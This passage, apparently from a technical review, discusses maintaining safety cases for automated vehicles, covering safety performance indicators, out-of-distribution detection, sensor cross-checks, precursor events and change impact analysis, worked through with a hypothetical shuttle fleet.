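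The 2015 work connected monitoring to changes in the argument. Denney and Pai (2024) write in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* that such approaches can suggest which part of an argument has failed but don't show how much the risk has changed. They therefore attach indicators to a model of how accidents happen and how safeguards prevent them. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, such as two failures in ten operations.

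Their worked example is an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. One safeguard switches the network off when the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. It failed in 8 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 75%. The operators then allow the aircraft to stray further before the switch-off, to save time, and the safeguard fails four times in ten operations by its original definition. Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones:

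(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%.

The estimated chance that the runway markings are obscured also rises from 5% to 6.7%. The probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49, though the risk is still categorized as "low". If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000 and exceeds the approved level, perhaps before any aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening practical drift, as distinct from drift in the environment.

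Ten operations are very little evidence, however. A safeguard that still failed one time in four would exceed the limit of two failures in 47% of such runs, and would fail at least four times in 22% of them. The example's method is useful, but a company that used these numbers would often investigate safeguards whose failure rate had not changed.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) proposes a life cycle for automated vehicles in which engineers start from a general safety argument, adapt it to one system, and maintain it after deployment. Its example is an automated truck whose operational design domain (ODD) excludes heavy snowfall. A safety performance indicator (SPI) measures how often the truck fails to detect heavy snowfall. If the SPI breaches its threshold, engineers analyse the cause and then either set a new threshold or change the argument.

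They expect many individual breaches early in commercial service to require only recalibration. That is plausible, since nobody can set every threshold correctly in advance, but a company that raises the threshold after each breach would never have to change its argument. Denney and Pai guard against one form of this by continuing to count violations of the original requirement after operators relax it. A written reason for every new threshold, approved by someone outside the operating team, would also help.

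Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) describe real applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, they try the idea on collaborative robots, which work next to people. These robots are convenient to study because standards already limit their force and speed, which a robot can measure directly. They derive indicators from the safety case and examine how well engineers can monitor, assess and update each part of it. They also propose using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot, to reduce uncertainty. A street has no equivalent of a force limit, so success with such robots would only partly carry over to the shuttle.

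In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) designed software labels that mark a claim as "Reopened" when a monitor detects a violated assumption. They have carried out only the design-time part of their approach, for a hypothetical robot that inspects nuclear stores.

### Scores for single inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use a simple version for software that finds runways in images. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of variation and the number of edges, and flags an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. If each measure flags 1% of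 ordinary images and the four are independent, together they flag about 3.9%.

Checking whether an input falls within the ODD is different from checking whether it resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the images in their original training set met the ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and angle, so an image can resemble the training data and still come from conditions the system was not designed for. Other monitors examine the network's internal values or outputs for signs of an error. Many papers also call these OOD detectors, but Dario and colleagues classify them separately because an unusual internal value may come from an unfamiliar input or from a mistake on a familiar one.

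Researchers often report FPR95, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines as the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold lets 95% of familiar ones through. At that threshold, the detector raises false alarms on the other 5% of familiar inputs. A shuttle that passes 400 people and vehicles an hour would then have 20 false alarms in that time, far too many for it to brake or call an operator each time.

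FPR95 can also hide misses. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, explain that most such methods for object detection only score objects that the detector has drawn a box around. If the detector misses a camel on the road and draws a box around something else, the camel gets no score. In one widely used set of test images, a standard detector drew no boxes in 59% of the images, and these images did not count against it.

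Montoya and colleagues therefore counted how many of the labelled unknown objects the methods identified as unknown. The average was about 14% for objects similar to the training classes, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs, but only 3% to 9% for the most dissimilar objects. Part of that difference may come from the detectors, because those tested on the most dissimilar objects had been trained on a different dataset and scored lower even on familiar objects. A lower confidence threshold would also give the methods more boxes to examine. These results are a poor basis for claiming that a vehicle will notice new kinds of road user, although Montoya and colleagues did not test models trained on both images and text, which may do better.

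Some methods avoid the problem by scoring every pixel or lidar point. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five driving benchmarks for such methods. Three contain unfamiliar things such as animals and unusual vehicles, and two contain small obstacles such as boxes and debris. These methods also raise false alarms. Li and colleagues describe many false positives from treating each pixel separately, with high uncertainty at the edges of objects.

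Lidar has received less attention. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows two older methods marking ordinary tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects. Its new method avoids this error and still finds armchairs, fallen branches and a yoga mat. The pictures are selected examples, so they show the kinds of error better than their frequency.

### Tests on batches

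When only the frequency of familiar inputs changes, no single input is unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calls for monitors that detect both unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. A batch test compares many recent inputs with a reference set and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance.

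Suppose the shuttles pass 400 pedestrians and scooter riders a day. If riders make up 2%, the company expects eight a day. An alarm set at 14 or more riders would go off by chance on about 3% of days, or roughly once a month, and would detect a rise to 5% on about 94% of days. This assumes that riders arrive independently. A school class passing on scooters can set off the alarm, so a weekly count compared with the same season last year would be more reliable.

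Large batches have the opposite problem, because a statistical test can flag changes too small to matter. Among 100,000 people, a rise from 2% to 2.2% is 4.5 standard deviations, so almost any test would flag it. But that rise only increases the detector's combined miss rate from 1.08% to 1.088%. The company should set its threshold by the size of change the safety case can tolerate, and use the test to decide whether it has enough data.

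Batch tests can also use data other than images. One method in the same review uses an adapted Student's t-test to compare a system's actual state with a model's prediction of how it will move. On the shuttle, such a test could compare actual and expected deceleration and reveal worn tyres, which do not change the camera images.

A company can also test crash counts for sudden changes, but the result depends on the source of the counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked for sudden changes in California's records of automated vehicles and found five in the mandatory collision reports. Only two of these also appeared in a database built from media reports. The number of incidents in that database was flat, while the number per mile driven was falling. A company that counts incidents without tracking distance driven can therefore miss a real rise or fall in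 the incident rate.

### Cross-checks between sensors

Software that detects objects separately with camera and lidar can use each sensor to check the other. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians pass, the camera misses 2% of them, the lidar misses 3%, and the misses are independent.

| | Lidar finds the pedestrian | Lidar misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the pedestrian | 9,506 | 294 |
| Camera misses the pedestrian | 194 | 6 |

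The sensors disagree about 488 people, or 4.9%. If the lidar deteriorates until it misses 6%, disagreement rises to 7.8%, even if the loss was too slow for its self-diagnosis. The company cannot observe the six people whom both sensors miss, but it can estimate their number from the other three cells:

294 × 194 / 9,506 ≈ 6.

The estimate of how many people both sensors miss is valid only if their misses are independent. If 50 more people became undetectable to both sensors, for example because neither detector had wheelchairs in its training data, the number of people detected by only one sensor would stay at 488 and the estimate at six, although the true number would be 56. The check works well when one sensor fails alone but poorly when both fail for the same reason, which may well happen with new kinds of road user.

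Some disagreements are harmless. A camera may detect a "pedestrian" on an advertising poster where the lidar measures a flat wall, or the two sensors may record a moving cyclist at slightly different times. A more basic difficulty, according to Dario and colleagues, is that there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for interpreting complex scenes. A lidar measures distance without a neural network, but the shuttle still needs trained software to distinguish a pedestrian from a post.

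### Harmless alarms and silent failures

An alarm about an unfamiliar input does not always mean danger. A freshly painted bus shelter may push an image's colour outside the usual range while the shuttle's detector still finds everyone waiting there. When the town moves a crossing, the shuttle's map becomes wrong, but the image scores stay normal.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can miss a failure because the model it monitors is poor. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) derives a condition under which this happens for models that predict the outcome of a control command. The detector scores the predicted outcome because the real one has not happened yet. If the model's predictions change too little when the command changes, the model predicts an ordinary outcome for an unusual command, and the detector accepts that prediction.

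In simplified form, let the real outcome change by at least m for each unit by which the command departs from a familiar one, and the prediction by at most L. If the error at the familiar command is at most ε, then at a distance d from it

error ≥ (m − L) × d − ε.

The detector's score rises by at most K × L × d, where K measures how sensitive the score is to the prediction. With m = 1, L = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and K = 1, a detector that raises an alarm only when the score rises by more than 0.5 accepts every command up to d = 2.5. At d = 2.5 the error is at least 1.9, which is 19 times the error at the familiar command. A smaller L makes the error larger and the alarm less likely.

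It therefore makes sense to judge monitors by the mistakes they catch, as Dario and colleagues do. They measure how many dangerous images a monitor rejects, how many it lets through, and how many safe images it rejects needlessly. When mistakes are rare, needless rejections can make up most of the alarms. Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 10,000 images, and a monitor flags 60 of those and 5% of the other 9,900. Only 60 of its 555 alarms, or 11%, concern a real mistake. Such an alarm is a good reason to save the recording for review, but often not to stop in traffic.

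### How long it takes to notice a rise in serious events

Serious events are the most direct evidence of danger but the slowest to accumulate. Suppose a fleet's safety case allows one serious event per million km and a change doubles the rate. If the events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Over 10 million km, the company would expect 10 events without the change and 20 with it. An alarm set to go off at 16 events has about a 5% chance of going off when nothing has changed and an 84% chance of detecting the doubled rate.

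Over a shorter distance, the trade-off between false alarms and missed rises is much worse. After 1 million km, an alarm set at three events would have an 8% chance of going off if the rate had not risen, and only a 32% chance of catching the rise if it had. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A company that applies the 16-event rule to ten successive stretches of 10 million km has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the rate has not risen.

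The time needed to drive 10 million km depends on the fleet. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites industry estimates that automated vehicles in the US had driven a total of 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. At that pace, they together covered 10 million km in just under a month. Four of the invented shuttles, each driving 25 laps a day, cover about 219,000 km a year and would need 46 years. At the doubled rate of serious events, any fleet will have had about ten extra events by the time it has driven 10 million km.

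### Hard braking as an earlier warning

Precursors are events that often come before crashes and happen much more frequently. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 does not allow reliance on crashes and other past losses alone, and also requires indicators that give warning beforehand. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's approach, in which a team works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. In these manoeuvres, a car brings itself to a safe state because it cannot continue. BMW says its system is operating within expected norms, but gives no thresholds with that statement.

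Suppose the shuttles brake hard 100 times per million km, and that this rate doubles along with the rate of serious events. The company then expects 10 cases of hard braking in 100,000 km before the change and 20 after it, so the 16-event alarm is just as reliable over a hundredth of the distance. The table compares this with less favourable assumptions. In each row, the alarm has about a 5% chance of going off falsely and an 84% chance of detecting the rise.

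| What the company counts | Rate per million km, before and after | Distance needed | Time for four shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious events | 1 → 2 | 10 million km | 46 years |
| All hard braking, if all of it doubles | 100 → 200 | 100,000 km | 5.5 months |
| All hard braking, if only a tenth of it doubles | 100 → 110 | 7.3 million km | 33 years |
| Only the tenth that doubles | 10 → 20 | 1 million km | 4.6 years |

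The third row is probably closer to real traffic than the second. Shuttles also brake hard for pigeons, cut-ins and false detections, so a new danger from scooter riders would affect only some of the hard braking. Counting all hard braking then loses most of its advantage over counting serious events. Narrower events, such as hard braking for scooter riders, accumulate more slowly, but counting them reveals the rise much sooner.

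The company has to show that hard braking and crashes have a common cause before it can use hard braking as a proxy for crashes. RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute, recommends that safety indicators have a causal link with the risk. Hard braking can also become rarer as the danger grows, because a shuttle that fails to detect a scooter rider does not brake for that rider. A software update that makes braking gentler could have the same effect. The company would therefore need a second indicator, such as how often a rider passes within a metre of a moving shuttle, measured by a sensor independent of the detector that missed the rider.

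It also has to show that the number of precursors per crash stays stable, including after changes to the vehicle or the streets. UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing what early indicators predicted with the losses that followed, and recalibrating the indicators. This comparison takes a lot of driving. If a fleet has 10 serious events and 1,000 cases of hard braking in 10 million km, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of serious events runs from about 5 to 18. The true ratio could therefore be roughly 55 to 200 cases of hard braking per serious event. A small operator could use a larger fleet's ratio, but would have to argue that the larger fleet's vehicles brake hard for the same reasons as its own and on similar streets.

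## Tracing a change through the safety case

After an alarm or a work order shows that something has changed, the company still has to find out which of its earlier results it can go on using. Repeating every test after every change would be so expensive that the company might put off useful repairs and upgrades. Change impact analysis is meant to avoid this. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) proposed a five-step procedure that later methods build on. The procedure was written for arguments drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), because the arrows in a GSN diagram already show which claims depend on which evidence.

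### Finding the damage

The company first has to recognise that a change challenges the safety case. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer in British trains that sounds when a train passes a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers act on the buzzer. If it sounds too often, they learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption becomes false even though nobody has altered the train. The same could happen in the shuttle's control room if nearly every call to the remote operator turned out to be harmless.

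An engineer then restates the change as a challenge to a named element of the argument, which can be a requirement, an item of evidence or a piece of context, and marks that element with a cross in the diagram. For example, "We have a new lidar" becomes "the range measurements (E2) describe a lidar that is no longer on the vehicle". The engineer does this because only elements of the diagram have links to follow.

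In the third step, the engineer follows those links. A challenge to a test result casts doubt on the claim that the result supports, and then on each claim above that one. If a claim itself changes, the engineer also checks its context and the evidence below it, which may not support the new wording. A challenge to an assumption or other context spreads furthest, because it affects the claim that the context is attached to and everything beneath that claim.

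For the shuttle, a new lidar directly challenges the range measurements (E2) and the self-diagnosis tests (E5). E2 is linked to the claim that the lidar detects obstacles far enough ahead, which is linked to the claim that the shuttle is safe. If e-scooters start using the route, they instead challenge an assumption about who uses it. If the company attached that assumption to the top claim, all eight items of evidence inherit it, including the braking tests (E3), although the shuttle's stopping distance does not depend on who is crossing.

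The links therefore identify only possible effects, and an engineer has to decide which are real. Kelly and McDermid call their rules pessimistic, and a later review, *Safety Case Maintenance*, found that existing methods in general are too. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down a reason whenever someone decides that a flagged element is unaffected. Those reasons deserve as much scrutiny as the new test results, because a wrong decision leaves outdated evidence in the case. If Waymo published a list of these decisions for its sixth-generation vehicles, outsiders could learn much of what they cannot now tell about the results it kept.

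GSN arrows also leave out some dependencies. The shuttle's engineers tuned the sensor model in their simulation (E4) to the lidar measurements (E2), but each item supports a different claim and no arrow joins them. Kelly and McDermid say engineers have to work out such dependencies before they use the diagram, and suggest recording them in a separate model.

### Choosing a response and repairing the argument

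Once the engineers know which parts of the safety case are damaged, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the company can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or produce more evidence. When e-scooters appear, the shuttle company could accept a higher rate of missed riders, if it can show that the risk is still tolerable. It could limit the shuttle to 20 km/h near the school, which would shorten its stopping distance from 12.8 m to 6.6 m. Or it could test the detector on images of e-scooter riders. The speed limit can start the same day, while new tests may take weeks, so a sensible company would probably do both.

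A response to a change is also a change and needs its own analysis. A slower shuttle may tempt drivers to overtake it beside the school, and neither the traffic count (E6) nor the simulation (E4) covers such overtaking.

The repair in the last step starts with the highest damaged claim and works down. Kelly and McDermid illustrate this with a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. One claim in its safety case is that the computer responds within five seconds. A calculation from the program code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and separate tests also supported the claim. If engineers later find a flaw in the tool that did the calculation, the 2.7-second claim loses its support, but the tests still support the five-second claim with some margin.

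The engineers could accept a weaker argument, wait and deal with several changes together, or replace the calculation with a different kind of argument. Kelly and McDermid think correcting the tool and rerunning the calculation is probably best, because nothing else was wrong. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, the five-second claim still holds, but the engineers have to update the number in the claim beneath it and the reference to the old results.

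In the reactor example, a margin and a second kind of evidence stopped the damage from spreading through the safety argument. Kelly and McDermid compare a margin to the crumple zone of a car and recommend building both into an argument from the start. The second kind of evidence helps only if it is not affected by the same fault. If the tests had relied on the same faulty tool, they would have lost their value too.

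### Tags and formulas on the evidence

An engineer can easily overlook an affected item in a large diagram. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, automate part of the search for such items in the safety case of a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera software detects an obstacle. They tag each item of evidence and each assumption with terms such as "braking distance" and "false positive", and keep the tagged items in a database. When the vehicle moves to another factory, a query for the relevant tags finds the items to examine.

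They also turn evidence and assumptions into measured quantities or formulas, so that software can evaluate them with new values. One claim in their example is that a false detection harms only the vehicle's performance, because it merely stops for nothing. This is true only if the vehicle behind does not run into it. Slightly simplified, their formula is

(gap ≥ follower's braking distance) and (false detection) → gap > 0 until the front vehicle has stopped.

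Suppose the follower drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs about 1.1 m to stop, so a gap of 1.5 m satisfies the condition. In another factory, the follower drives at 2 m/s and needs 2 m to stop, so the same gap is too short. An engineer who searched for "braking distance" would find this item even if they were thinking about speed and had forgotten that false detections matter.

A formula can also be true when the vehicles collide. Suppose both drive at 2 m/s with a gap of exactly 2 m, and the front vehicle stops within one second, over a distance of 1 m. If the follower's driver takes a second to react, 1 m of the gap is left when the front vehicle stops, which satisfies the formula. But the follower still needs 2 m to brake, so it hits the front vehicle a moment later. Cheng and colleagues note that they simplified the formula substantially, and a longer time window would catch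 this case. The example still shows why someone should review the formulas as carefully as the evidence.

They reason similarly that a higher camera frame rate cannot make the vehicle less safe, because it detects obstacles sooner and travels a shorter distance before it stops. This is right for stopping distance, but more frames also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, which matters if another claim in the safety case limits how often the vehicle may stop without cause.

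Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If all the evidence still holds, engineers update the stored values and close the task. If some of it fails but more data or better performance would restore it, they renew that evidence and keep the argument. Otherwise they have to restructure the argument, probably by hand. Restructuring is needed, for example, when the software switches from detecting whole objects to labelling every pixel, because the two methods produce different kinds of error.

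Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but did not measure how often its queries miss an affected item. Inconsistent wording is an obvious risk, since a query for "braking distance" will not find an item tagged "stopping distance". In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues reduce that risk by linking claims directly to entries in the hazard list, the requirements list and the system design. Software then warns the engineer when someone deletes a requirement that a claim refers to, adds a hazard that no claim covers, or changes the design after the last verification.

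### From new inputs to data and requirements

Formulas suit physical quantities such as distances, but much of the evidence for a learned detector consists of data. In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) start from the detector's input space, the range of people, objects, light and weather it may have to handle. When the input space changes, their partly automated method analyses the effect on datasets and performance requirements and recommends how the safety engineer should respond. They demonstrate it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

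In this kind of analysis, the shuttle company would first check whether the test images contain any e-scooter riders, and then whether they contain enough. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 5% of riders. It needs at least 59 independent images of riders with no misses, because a detector that misses 5% would pass this test only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). For a limit of 1%, it needs 299 images. A few dozen pictures from one afternoon, many showing the same child, would be too few and would not be independent.

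The performance requirements also have to change. A requirement to detect everyone within 4 m of the shuttle's path may be adequate for pedestrians but not for riders, who travel about four times as far while the shuttle stops. If the company only added images of riders, it could show that the detector meets a requirement that doesn't adequately protect them.

The method covers only arguments that the data are sufficient, so it would not reveal whether the shuttle's planner predicts a rider's path correctly. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) adds that the method works with one particular argument template and relies on existing links between the system and the safety case.

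### How far a value may move before a claim fails

Many changes alter a value without making any claim false. In Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat's *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, the sensitivity of a requirement to a value B is

ΔB / B,

where ΔB is the smallest change in B that makes the requirement false. A small result means that the value has little room to move.

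The claim about stopping distance, for example, is that the shuttle can stop for a pedestrian in dark clothes whom the lidar first detects 15 m ahead. The table gives the limit for each value if the other three stay the same.

| Value | Now | Limit | Change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30 km/h | 32.9 km/h | +10% |
| Lidar range | 15 m | 12.8 m | −14% |
| Deceleration | 4 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² | −20% |
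| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.76 s | +52% |

If a software update lengthens the reaction time to 0.6 seconds, the claim is still true, and the company need not repeat the braking tests or the lidar measurements. But the update uses up nearly 40% of the spare distance, so the company has to recalculate the other limits. Changes can also add up. If lidar range and deceleration both fall by 10%, each is still within its own limit, but the shuttle needs 13.8 m to stop and doesn't detect the pedestrian until it is 13.5 m away.

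A safety contract records such a limit and the conditions under which it applies. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate write contracts that cover a change in one value or in several at once. They derive the limits from a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can cause an unwanted event, used to calculate that event's probability.

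Their example is an aircraft braking system with two computer channels, each with its own power supply. The probability of losing the braking commands must not exceed 33 in a million per flight, and the current estimate is 1.5 in a million. A replacement power supply that is 4.4 times as likely to fail stays within its contract, so engineers keep the structure of the argument and replace only the descriptions and evidence that concern the old model. A supply that is 74 times as likely to fail breaks the contract for its channel, but unused margin elsewhere in the fault tree covers the excess, and the probability of losing the braking commands is 28 in a million, still within the requirement. If the supply is 89 times as likely to fail, that probability reaches 39 in a million and the system needs major changes.

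The system can tolerate such poor power supplies because it usually fails only if both of them fail on the same flight. This assumes that they fail independently. Suppose that 1% of failures of the second replacement affected both channels at once, perhaps because of a manufacturing defect. These failures alone would add 50 in a million, which is over the limit. The contract template of Jaradat and colleagues lists independence among its assumptions, so an engineer who uses it has to check independence as well as the failure probability on the new supplier's data sheet.

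*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) also compares the limits in contracts with operational data, so these limits are similar to safety performance indicators. For learned components, sensitivity analysis is useful mainly for setting a target, such as how many pedestrians a retrained detector can miss before a claim fails. Only new tests can measure whether the detector meets that target.

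### Four changes to the shuttle

*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) describes software that marks every element of a safety case as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". In the paper's example, a car's power sliding door must not move when the car is travelling faster than 15 km/h, and the designers remove a backup switch that enforces this. The software marks the claims and evidence that refer to the switch as "revise". It marks a claim about the main door controller as "recheck" because the design links the controller to the switch.

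The next table uses similar marks for the shuttle's eight items of evidence. "Keep" means the result still describes the shuttle and its route. "Check" means an engineer has to look into a possible effect, and "repeat" means the company needs at least some new results.

The company has replaced every lidar with the successor model and retrained the software that processes lidar data. In the other cases, children have started riding e-scooters to the new school, the town has moved and resurfaced a crossing, or a mechanic has found haze on a front camera lens, which the shuttle's self-diagnosis had not reported.

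| Evidence | New lidar | E-scooters arrive | Rebuilt crossing | Hazed camera lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 Test images | Check: valid only if the camera detector uses no lidar data | Repeat: the images lack riders | Check: people look the same, but a new shelter may hide them | Repeat: the images came through clear lenses |
| E2 Lidar range | Repeat: the measurements describe the old model | Check: riders approach from further to the side | Keep: the lidar is the same | Check: its window has had the same weather and cleaning |
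| E3 Braking tests | Keep: brakes, tyres and load are the same | Keep: stopping distance does not depend on who crosses | Check: the new surface may offer less grip | Keep: the brakes are the same |
| E4 Simulation | Repeat: the sensor model reproduces the old lidar | Repeat: the simulated street lacks riders | Repeat: the simulated crossing is in the old place | Repeat: the simulated camera has a clear lens |
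| E5 Self-diagnosis tests | Repeat: the alarm thresholds suit the old lidar | Keep: sensors fail in the same ways | Keep: sensors fail in the same ways | Repeat: the shuttle missed a real fault |
| E6 Traffic count | Keep: traffic is the same | Repeat: the mix has changed | Repeat: people cross in a different place | Keep: traffic is the same |
| E7 Operator drills | Check: the shuttle may call for help for new reasons | Check: riders may cause new kinds of call | Check: operators practised with the old layout | Check: operators see through the same camera |
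| E8 Driving record | Check: the old lidar was on the vehicle | Check: the route had few riders | Check: no lap included the new crossing | Check: nobody knows when the haze began |

The company has to rerun the simulation after every change because the simulation models both the vehicle and the street. It cannot repeat years of driving, so it has to check each time whether the existing driving record still applies. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that earlier driving is not automatically representative of new conditions.

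Evidence marked "repeat" may still be partly usable. When e-scooters arrive, the old results are still good evidence about pedestrians, but the company has to add images of riders and weight the two groups by the new traffic count. The marks also depend on how the company responds to a change. If the mechanic replaces the hazed lens with an identical clear one and realigns the camera, the company can keep the old test images (E1) and simulation (E4). It still has to repeat the self-diagnosis tests (E5), because the other shuttles rely on the alarm that failed.

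Rerunning a simulation may take a night, while a new traffic count may take weeks. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose labelling evidence in advance with the effort needed to produce it again. After a change, engineers would classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, then plan the new work according to the effort required and its importance for safety. For the shuttle, it would make sense to start the traffic count first and restrict the service in the meantime.

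### Missing links and unstated assumptions

None of the eight items in the table covers the shuttle's map, which becomes wrong when the town moves a crossing. An engineer could complete every check and repetition in the third column and still send the shuttle out with the crossing in the wrong place on its map, because the procedure can flag only assumptions that someone wrote down.

Automatic marking can make such a gap harder to notice. In the sliding door example, one claim has no link to any component, so the software marks it for reuse. It would give the same mark to a claim that does depend on the switch if someone had forgotten to record the link. Kokaly and colleagues have shown that their method misses no affected element, but this holds only if the links are complete. A reviewer who sees the label "reuse" may therefore be more confident in the claim than the links justify.

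Links to the surroundings are probably the easiest to forget, because nobody sends the company a list of what a town contains, as a supplier does for parts. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes understanding how safety documents relate to the operating environment as a precondition for managing changes to the operational design domain (ODD).

Learned software also makes changes harder to trace. In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A trained network has no such lines, as Gauerhof and colleagues at Bosch point out in a paper reprinted in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024). Safety specialists often write the requirements while other teams collect the data and train the network, so people have to deliberately create and maintain the links between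 requirements, data and test results. If the data team stops collecting images at dusk, for instance, the safety team may not learn that the evidence no longer supports one of its claims.

### Networks without internal boundaries

Impact analysis works best when a system consists of parts with known connections. If the shuttle has one detector for camera images and another for lidar data, a new lidar does not change the camera detector, and the "check" for E1 in the first column can quickly be changed to "keep". Many modern detectors instead use a single network trained on data from both sensors. Retraining that network for the new lidar can change all of its numbers, including those used to process camera images. E1 then needs repeating, even though the cameras, the street and the pedestrians are the same.

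Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, write that engineers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the training data affect a model. Current practice would therefore require a full assessment and a new safety case for every retrained model. If a company retrains its detector every month, traditional impact analysis would save almost no work on the detector itself, though the company could still avoid repeating the braking tests.

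Picardi and colleagues propose limiting retraining so that less of the safety case needs new work. Engineers can freeze large parts of a network and train only some layers on new data, a technique called transfer learning. The arguments about the frozen parts and the old data might then remain valid. But Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained model.

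Reusing old test evidence for frozen layers seems more promising when engineers add e-scooter riders as a class than when they change the lidar. With the added class, the frozen layers process pedestrians exactly as before, although the retrained layers may still classify pedestrians differently. A new lidar gives the frozen layers unfamiliar data, so the old tests no longer show how well those layers work, even though their weights are unchanged.

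*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with models that a supplier maintains. The supplier may update such a model outside the system owner's control, which undermines the assumption that the version in service is the one that was assessed. If the shuttle company bought its detector as an online service, an update might not produce a work order.

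### Interfaces, regression tests and full re-assessment

One remedy is to create the boundaries that the network lacks by keeping separate camera and lidar detectors and specifying the form and quality of what each passes on. For example, the company could require each detector to output a list of people with positions correct to within 50 cm, and set a maximum share of pedestrians it may miss. If a retrained lidar detector meets the same limits, the evidence about the planner may remain valid. Ma and colleagues' tests on rare road users showed that separate detectors need not perform worse.

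Limiting each detector's errors does not limit the errors they share. In the earlier example of 10,000 pedestrians, the camera missed 200, and the lidar missed only six of those. A new lidar detector could miss no more pedestrians in total than the old one and still miss all 200 that the camera misses. Each detector would still meet its limit, but the number of pedestrians missed by both would rise from six to 200. An agreed interface therefore also needs a limit on shared errors, and a test that runs both detectors on the same scenes.

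Another remedy is to rerun a broad set of old tests after every change, including tests that no link connects to the change. These regression tests take little work for software because the images and simulated scenes already exist. Cheng and colleagues recommend redoing some tests even when the analysis finds all evidence intact, because the argument may have gaps. For the shuttle, rerunning the image tests would show that a jointly trained network had become worse at finding pedestrians, even if the safety case treated the camera and lidar as separate.

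Engineers should compare the results image by image as well as in total. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 90. The total has improved, but 40 of those 90 may be pedestrians the old detector found. If most of the 40 are waiting at the hospital stop, the shuttle has become more dangerous there.

Regression tests cannot cover situations missing from the old test set, such as the wheelchairs at the hospital stop. New recordings from the route can help, particularly if someone who did not choose the original test set selects them.

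The most cautious response to a large change is to reassess the whole system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, requires impact analysis after every safety-relevant change, including the replacement or recalibration of a sensor. It suggests that targeted regression tests may be enough for minor changes, but that the whole system may need a new evaluation after changes to the machine's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour.

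The company cannot always tell from these categories which kind of change it is dealing with. In the cross-sensor experiments, changing the lidar cut some detectors' scores by more than half, although a lidar swap may look minor on the work order. Moving a crossing takes a lot of construction but may not affect the detector's performance. The company would do better to judge a change by how many claims the change may affect, and how well the company understands the connections, than by its physical size. When the company cannot explain why an item belongs under "keep", it should treat the item as a "check".

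A full re-assessment helps reveal unstated assumptions only if the team questions the argument afresh. A team that works through the old hazard list and the same eight items will overlook the map again. If the team instead drives the rebuilt route, lists everything the shuttle relies on there, and looks for the evidence behind each entry, it has a reasonable chance of noticing that nothing in the safety case covers the map.

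## What reviews, surveys and tool trials show about impact analysis

Worked examples make impact analysis look easier than it is, because the author already knows which evidence the change affects. In a company, someone has to find the affected items among hundreds of documents. Wrongly flagging an item leads to an unnecessary check or repeated test. Missing an affected item is worse, because a claim then stays in the safety case after its support has become invalid.

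### Twenty-six approaches on paper

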